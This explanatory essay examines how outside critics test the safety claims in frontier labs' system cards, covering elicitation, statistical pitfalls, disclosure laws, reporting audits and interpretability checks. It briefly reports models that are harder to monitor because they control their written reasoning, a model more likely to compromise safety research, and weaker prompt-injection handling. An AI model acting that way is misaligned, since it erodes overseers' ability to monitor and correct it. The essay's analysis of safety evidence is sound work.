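# Norms for publicly contesting the safety claims of frontier AI labs

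## What labs claim about safety and who checks it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (some labs say "model card") that reports its safety tests and explains why it considers the release acceptable. Other people often disagree with that reasoning, but there are few formal rules for doing so. No journal referees a system card before publication, and no regulator routinely checks its argument. Critics and labs have had to work out between themselves how to test a claim, whether to warn the lab first, and what kind of answer the lab then owes.

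Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, traces the documents that labs release with their models to a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a short note on a trained model's intended use and evaluation data. By 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages. Samadi compared eight release documents from four companies and found that they now work, more or less, as safety cases, in which the company has to persuade readers that it had done enough testing and put enough protections in place to release the model.

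The evaluations reported in a card test what a model can do, or what it tends to do when it has the chance to misbehave. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to draw out the model's full ability with tools, better prompts and repeated attempts. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence of safety. OpenAI acknowledged this in the card for its o1 model, which, as Samadi notes, described the results as a lower bound on risk. Interpretability results are a different kind of evidence, in which researchers examine the numerical activity inside the model and try to infer something from it, such as whether the model has registered a conversation as a test.

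A safety framework is a lab's policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them, set out in advance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the core of any such policy. The lab identifies capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risk without extra protection. It also detects when a model reaches them and prepares the protection.

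### From a test score to a release

The reasoning in a typical card goes from a test result to a threshold, then to a safeguard, and finally to the decision to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows each of these steps for biological and chemical weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, with Fable available to everyone and Mythos to vetted organisations. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

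For CB-1, Anthropic relied partly on automated tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks that involve planning how to acquire a pathogen from end to end. Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse when asked to design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies, meeting all five criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, though Anthropic doubts that this test is a good proxy for working biology. The company concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and treated it as if it had. It applied real-time classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), controls on who may bypass them, a bug bounty and security against theft of the model. With these safeguards, it judged the remaining catastrophic risk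 "low, but still not negligible", and released the model.

By contrast, Anthropic decided that the model falls short of CB-2, a view it says it holds "with some uncertainty". The evidence is mixed. Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, and none rated it the equal of a world-leading specialist. They caught order-of-magnitude errors and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. But in a separate exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The best team without a plant specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Another competent reader could weigh these findings differently, and Anthropic had a product to launch when it made its judgement.

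Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself stop a release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, confirmed that the model meets the Critical threshold, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that day. It justified the release by the protections it had added, including stronger resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) and monitoring of the model's actions for signs of misaligned behaviour. Once a lab concedes that a model has a dangerous capability, the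 dispute moves to the safeguards, and readers need to know how the lab tested them.

Labs can also change the thresholds and the promises attached to them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which reviewers grade nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own red lines. A critic who holds a lab to its framework has to check which version was in force.

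### How much the documents differ

The Fable 5.1 card is 212 pages long. Forty pages cover general capabilities such as coding, mathematics and office work, and 27 cover the model's possible welfare. The alignment chapter, on whether the model pursues aims its makers did not intend, includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of itself.

OpenAI published the Astra card as a single web page without page numbers. It has a little under two-thirds as much text as Anthropic's card. It opens with seven headline findings, most of them favourable. One clearly unfavourable finding is that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI has kept adding appendices to the page, covering two further models and a line of always-on agents, so a critic who cites "the Astra card" needs to give a date.

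Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has a section on independent external testing for each of the three areas of misuse it covers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* is less detailed and refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for information on architecture and training data.

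xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is narrower in scope than any of these. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and reports tests for dangerous capabilities in the same three areas that Google covers. Anthropic and Google also assess whether a model could speed up AI research itself, which would make every other risk arrive sooner. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers faulted xAI for having no data on that question and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

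Across the nine companies, the Institute's grades for sharing information run from B+ for Anthropic to D- for DeepSeek and Mistral. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. The grades average the judgements of seven reviewers who chose their own weights, so a gap of half a grade means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is harder to dismiss. The length of a company's safety documents doesn't settle how transparent it is either. Samadi warns that length can make a document opaque, but also finds that Google's short card for Gemini 3 Pro makes sense only alongside a separate, fuller report. Samadi judges long and short documents alike by whether a reader can follow the steps from the evidence to the decision.

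### What the law requires

For most of the history of safety reports, labs could publish as much or as little as they liked. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google would release a fuller safety report only "once per model family", and that OpenAI would not release one for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Legislators have since limited that freedom.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks that states how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made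 reasonably and in good faith. This ban is the closest any of the three regimes comes to a legal standard for what a card may claim, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so a critic who thinks a card is misleading cannot sue under the Act.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

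In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must write a safety framework and a report on each model, and send both to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks, so European officials may read arguments that outside critics never see.

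Anthropic says its compliance framework addresses the Californian and European regimes. Neither those regimes nor New York's requires labs to answer critics.

### Who disputes the claims, and what they can see

Outside critics work from published documents and public access to the model. Anthropic launched the next version of its model on November 9, 2026. Two days later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a prolific critic who writes a newsletter on AI, accused the company of gaslighting its readers about whether the model can automate research. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic had said that the earlier model did not cross the threshold for automating research because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress and the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's senior researchers. Outsiders can object that the definition is too generous or the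 reasoning thin, but they cannot check the company's internal measurements. They also cannot repeat most of the weapons tests, since Anthropic ran many of them on a version of the model without the usual refusals, which it does not offer to the public.

Invited evaluators get more access. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, tested Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic also gives some external testers versions of the model without its safety training, but Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the system card. Labs set the terms of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant it through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees.

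Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, also test models by agreement with the labs, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyber operations that private testers lack. Other parts of government can order a model off the market, even if no one has independently reviewed its system card. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of the model's release.

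Staff at rival labs run the same kinds of test on their own models, so they are well placed to notice an odd set-up or weak elicitation. But they mostly have the same access to a competitor's model as any customer. Anthropic, for example, generally compares its models with those of other developers using the developers' published results or public leaderboards. Rivals also have a commercial reason to find fault, so readers will discount their criticism somewhat.

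A lab's employees can see the most, including raw transcripts, tests left out of the system card, and the discussion before the release. They are also the least free to publish what they know, although SB 53 protects some whistleblowers.

### Why so much depends on custom

Scientific publishing and financial reporting both have established ways of handling disputed claims. A journal editor picks independent referees and can refuse to publish until the author has dealt with their objections. After publication, critics can submit a reply to the same journal. A financial auditor checks a company's books against a common standard and signs an opinion that investors rely on. Both systems sometimes fail, and companies pay their own auditors. But each system gives someone other than the claim's author a recognised right to examine the claim and object to it.

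A system card has no editor, and nobody commissions replies to it. Labs do correct their own documents, but they decide which corrections to list. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists small corrections made two days after release.

Brundage and colleagues want something closer to a financial audit, in which independent experts see confidential material and judge it against agreed standards. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the proposal. Their description of current practice is still hard to fault. They point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and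 place the best current practice at the lowest; the top two are not yet feasible.

Critics also have little time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and Fable 5.1 on September 1, then announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A critic who began examining the 5.1 card on the day it appeared had ten weeks before the model was superseded. Google releases its smaller models even faster, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated about three weeks apart. A refereed paper would seldom appear in time. Criticism of a test can remain relevant after the model is superseded, because labs reuse tests from one card to the next. All three of the automated virology and DNA tests in the Fable 5.1 card had appeared in earlier cards. But criticism of how one particular model behaved has to come out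 within weeks, so critics publish most of it on blogs and social media, where no editor will ask the lab for a response.

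## Testing whether a system card's evidence supports its conclusion

A critic who has only the published system card can still check whether its evidence supports its conclusion. The critic writes down what the lab claims, collects the results it offers as evidence, and looks for the score that would have led the lab to a different conclusion. If the card gives no such score, the critic asks whether any result could have changed the conclusion. Elicitation needs a separate check, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities can make a capable model look harmless.

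*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined whether the latest reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported their conclusions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website on what AI companies do about safety, worked from public documents. The main complaint was that the companies published results that often looked strong, then concluded that the models were safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

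### Strong results, reassuring conclusions

OpenAI said its o3 model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so had not yet crossed the company's High threshold. Its evidence was four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described one test as reaching saturation, meaning that scores were too high to tell a good model from a better one. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI didn't say what score would have meant that o3 had crossed the threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the results suggested that o3 did have the dangerous capability, and certainly didn't rule it out.

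Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help a user through the key stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing but shared only the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. A reader couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

Anthropic published more than either. It said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusions. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a model can be weaker than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also found that Anthropic had dropped a warning from an earlier card.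 In the Claude Sonnet 3.7 card, Anthropic wrote that scores on one set of biology tests had become too high for the tests to rule anything out. In the Claude 4 card, it said only that its models were below the threshold.

Even a published threshold can be hard to interpret. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, looked at a trial in which Anthropic compared how well people could plan to acquire a bioweapon with and without Opus 4. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score, or 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, but Anthropic did not state the maximum. Ho and Berg accept that a lab may keep its scoring rubric private to avoid helping attackers. Publishing the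 maximum score, however, seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

On cyberattacks, OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Yet its Deep Research agent solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not define sufficient success. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three of its simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4's performance must have been high, but Anthropic still ruled out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did explain why it relied on another type of challenge, saying that a model without the skills tested there would be unlikely to help an expert attacker. Stein-Perlman was asking for this kind of explanation, though Anthropic gave it less prominence than the network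 results. Stein-Perlman conceded that Google's scores were low enough to point towards safety.

### When a low score is good evidence

Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) that a test supports a finding of safety only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Righetti applied this standard to o1-preview. OpenAI said the model could not replace the hands-on laboratory skills a novice lacks. It had begun developing a laboratory study, but it released the model before the study was finished and cited three multiple-choice tests instead.

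The first, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. This is easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have suggested that the model could not do the real work either. The final version of o1-preview scored 81%, while human experts with access to Google scored about 79%. On the second, a test of unwritten know-how, a near-final version scored 69.1%, and OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. Only the third test, on planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, showed a gap between the model and experts. The model scored 39.4% and experts scored 60%, while guessing would have scored 20%.

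Even that gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Some weapons require no DNA work of this kind, so a model could fail the test and still help a novice. The model also had to answer in one go and without the specialised software that the experts used. However, when the US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview and other models such software, it saw no clear effect on their scores, which favoured OpenAI on this point. Righetti could not say whether o1-preview had crossed OpenAI's threshold, and doubted that OpenAI could. Righetti also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make the analysis possible. Open Philanthropy had funded two of the three tests.

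This reasoning partly favours the labs. A low score on an easier test is strong evidence that a model can't do the harder task, and a critic who dismisses every low score as poor testing is asking for too much. High scores are harder to interpret. Ho and Berg point out that written tests leave out manual skill and access to a laboratory, which people sceptical of the threat regard as the main obstacles. A model could outscore every expert on a written test and still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that current tests are weak evidence of whether a model can do work that requires long memory and learning on the job. The reader couldn't see why Anthropic had then treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently.

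If a model's scores are high, none of this is a good reason to claim that it lacks the capability. Ambiguous evidence supports saying that the capability cannot be ruled out, as Anthropic did when it applied stronger protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought that decision was largely justified.

### How much depends on the tester

Stein-Perlman's most striking example of weak elicitation comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. A score of 1 corresponds very roughly to a human expert's performance, and higher scores are possible. On a subset of the tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, more than twice what Anthropic got from the newer model. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

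Anthropic had warned readers that because of "internal infrastructural differences" its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores", and said it hoped to narrow the differences. In a companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman called this obfuscation and wanted Anthropic to cite METR's figure and say how much of the gap came from elicitation. But Stein-Perlman also admitted that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that the post hadn't investigated it, so part of the gap could come from scoring. The comparison makes Anthropic's 0.24 poor support for its conclusion that Sonnet 3.7 could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic tested badly. Anthropic also ran one of the tasks only four times, although the results varied a lot between runs.

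Meta is a clearer case. It tested its models' hacking skills without letting them use tools or reason step by step, and concluded from the low scores that the models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. Other researchers allowed both, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous. Meta reached a true conclusion from a test that couldn't support it. In the next version of its tests, Meta listed the lack of tools as a limitation but used the same method.

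The number of attempts a model gets also affects its score. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models one try at each AI research task. Google DeepMind did the same at first and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test in this area. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries. The chance that it fails ten independent tries in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 65%. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but its score stays at 10% after ten tries. Real models fall between these extremes, so nobody can work out the score for ten tries from the score for one. The formula doesn't explain Google's jump either, since a score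 of 0.15 doesn't necessarily mean a 15% chance of success.

Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that a model that passes a task 10% of the time can probably be improved without much trouble. It later reported single attempts for tests of this kind. Stein-Perlman preferred the original plan but acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed. The better choice probably depends on whether the user can recognise a success. The case for counting many attempts is therefore stronger for software and hacking, where a programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, than for biology, where a novice has no quick way to tell which of ten laboratory procedures is correct.

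### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Trials with human participants avoid part of the elicitation problem because people can rephrase a question or correct the model's mistakes, but these trials have statistical problems of their own. An early example, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested whether GPT-4 made it easier to find the information needed for a biological attack.

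OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned GPT-4 got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants attempted five tasks covering the stages from planning to release. Expert graders, who did not know which participants had GPT-4, scored the answers out of ten. With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that the differences were not statistically significant and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

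Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some significant results by luck. With 50 independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. To guard against this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. It had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people. If it counted every combination, it made 50 comparisons and the limit fell to 0.1%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, and so made no correction.

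Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thought this footnote undermined the study. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether access to GPT-4 made people more accurate, and one test would have answered it. This is a good objection, because the correction makes sense for someone who wants to know which of the five stages GPT-4 helps with, but it obscures the answer to the study's original question.

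Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 were more likely to reach a high score, and Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks. If the stronger biologists happened to land in the GPT-4 group, that group would do better on every task. Marcus also noted that on one task, formulation, 16% of experts with GPT-4 (four of 25) reached the high score, compared with 4% of those without it (one of 25). If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 were going to succeed anyway, a random split would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

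Even if OpenAI was right to make the correction, a result that isn't significant is compatible with a range of real effects as well as with no effect, and in a small study that range is wide. The best estimate for the experts was still 0.88 points. OpenAI acknowledged that with about 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants. To show that the uplift was "at most" mild, OpenAI would have needed to define mild and show that even the top of the plausible range met that definition. It acknowledged that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

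OpenAI had considered most of this. It wrote that the special version of GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information about biological threats. It also warned that standard statistics guard against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could do far more harm. OpenAI kept the sample small partly to limit how many people learned something about making biological weapons by taking part. For the same reason, it withheld the full task list and scoring rubric, though it published one task and some scoring examples. Marcus wanted a larger group of experts and a single test announced in advance. OpenAI also planned to use its data to choose a better sample size.

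Others dropped much of the caution when they passed the result on. One forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, although the poster conceded in the text that the study was too small to detect small effects. The poster later added a note about Marcus's objection. Walsh thought researchers at the RAND Corporation had overstated their findings too. They had tested only whether chatbots helped small teams write attack plans, but concluded that the models do not increase the risk of an attack.

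### Audits with a fixed checklist

Stein-Perlman described the examples of bad elicitation as cherry-picked, because the public information did not allow a systematic analysis. The contents of the reports, however, can be analysed systematically. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Reed, Righetti and others had developed in consultation with experts from government, companies and elsewhere. STREAM covers automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to a single test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. The criteria include whether a report states how many questions a test has, how human experts did on it and what result would have changed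 the conclusion.

Two of the researchers independently assessed most of the tests, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their findings to the labs' safety teams before finishing. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported tests in Anthropic's Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and those in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report showed that current practice could at least partly meet them. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question from its tests, fully described its elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

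The omissions can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The equal scores suggest that o3 was no better. But when the test's developer, SecureBio, asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use this harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI's choice was hardly negligent. Google's charts also look different with human scores added. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts took the harder format of the virology test.

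Labs have reasons for withholding details of their tests. An example question might reveal something dangerous, and a published test can end up in a later model's training data, which ruins the test. A detailed account of elicitation might help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues accept these concerns but suggest that a lab could publish one question with the name of the pathogen removed, as OpenAI did in 2024, or let an independent body see the details and vouch for the method. They also accept that a lab may want to weigh all its evidence together instead of committing to a fixed score, but they argue that it could still announce beforehand what pattern of results would worry it, and remain free to revise that view. Their audit covers only three reports, chosen because they were among the most detailed available, and its criteria measure reporting, not the quality of the tests.

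Two broader audits were presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 documents by 12 developers. A reader could check 21% of them, or about 13 claims, using only the information released alongside them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran it. Clearer writing would fix the first two without giving anyone access to a model. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no support.

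These percentages don't measure how many of the claims are false, because a lab can make a true statement that no outsider can check. The two studies also used different scales. Mahule's figure is weak evidence about frontier labs because Hugging Face hosts models from thousands of developers.

An audit of a single card can examine more closely what the lab chose to emphasise. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula, summarises a comparison of Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because Anthropic had used internal test software, large computing budgets or settings not available to customers. They found similar practices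 at the other two labs, and thought Anthropic was better than both at comparing models and at disclosing when test questions had leaked into training data. They also criticised a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users.

Their sharpest criticism is that Anthropic emphasized a reassuring conclusion and gave signs of declining safety little prominence. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. They also cite worse handling of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and of conversations about self-harm. The card only partly supports this criticism. Anthropic mentioned the self-harm problem in the executive summary, on the first page of the main text. It also said there that the model was broadly comparable to its predecessors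 on prompt injection and had achieved the best result yet on one external test. Both accounts of prompt injection can be true, since the card covers several tests of it. The criticism is strongest for the safety research finding, which Anthropic left out of the executive summary while describing the model's alignment there as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

### How the 2026 cards differ

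Labs have largely given up the claim that Stein-Perlman found least convincing. Ten days after the critique appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach its High threshold for biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how much protection was enough. Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now argued that their safeguards would stop people from misusing or stealing the models.

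The question now concerns a higher threshold, whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic is more open about its doubts on this than it was in 2025. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It said the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

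The safety framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 also places less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the risk chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This change probably reflects how hard the tests are to interpret. It also makes the card's conclusion harder to contest, because no particular result would clearly have changed it.

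For example, the system card for Fable 5.1 describes Anthropic's test of whether a version of the model without safeguards could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being manipulated were simulated. Both reasons are sensible, but simulated people would have been just as unrealistic if the model had scored low, and a critic would want to know whether Anthropic would have called a low score inconclusive too.

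Some of the newer arguments compare one model with another. In July 2026 Anthropic supported its assessment of Claude Opus 5 partly by saying that it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release. This is a better argument than the 2025 comparison between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, because in that case Anthropic suspected the stronger model of being dangerous. But the argument still depends on the earlier assessment of Fable 5. In the Opus 5 card Anthropic said it had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low", but in the executive summary of the Fable 5 card it had called the risk "low". In September it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

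## Disputing interpretability results

A critic who doubts a test score can sometimes rerun the test on the public model. Claims about what happens inside a model are harder to check, because a researcher needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a way to read and alter its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their leading models private, so critics look for flaws in the method or repeat the experiment on an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

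Working out exactly what a lab is claiming helps critics choose the right test. Suppose the lab links one neuron, a single unit of the network, to days of the week. It might mean only that the neuron represents days of the week. A critic can undermine that claim by showing that the evidence would look just as good in a network that has learned nothing. The lab might also mean that the description "days of the week" predicts when the neuron is active. A critic can test this on new sentences, some with days in them and some without, and count how often the prediction is wrong. Or the lab might mean that the neuron helps cause the output, for example when the model works out which day follows Tuesday. A neuron could respond to every weekday without the model ever using it, so the critic has to change the neuron's activity and see whether the answer changes more than it does when neurons picked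 at random are altered.

### Machine-written descriptions of neurons

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model with public weights. It scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked the results. Researchers have largely moved on from single neurons, but the dispute shows how to test a description and a causal claim separately.

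Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words and phrases its description covered, and the description covered 50% of those on which the neuron was active. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday". The descriptions did contain information, since descriptions paired with neurons at random predicted almost nothing.

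OpenAI's score missed many of these errors because it used only ten text samples per neuron, five showing the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001", the score can reveal the mistake only if one of the five random samples contains "2001". If a fraction p of all samples contain it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^5. When p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score.

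For the causal test, Huang and colleagues used prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The capital of Canada is". If a group of neurons carries the location, copying in their activity from a prompt about another country should make the model name that country's capital. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons, except on tasks involving numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity correlated with the relevant words had far more effect. The network contained neurons that mattered to these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor guide to finding them.

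OpenAI made this audit possible by choosing an open model and publishing its descriptions. Two of the OpenAI researchers also discussed the evaluation method with their critics, who thanked them in the paper.

### The random-network control

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to separate these responses. It converts the activations at one layer, a list of numbers x, into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original list as x ≈ Wz + b, where W and b are learned in training. Each column of W is a pattern of activity, and z specifies how much of each pattern to use. Because the autoencoder can use only a few patterns at a time, researchers hope each one will correspond to a recognisable concept. They call these patterns features, and usually ask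 a language model to describe them. Anthropic used this method in 2024 to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

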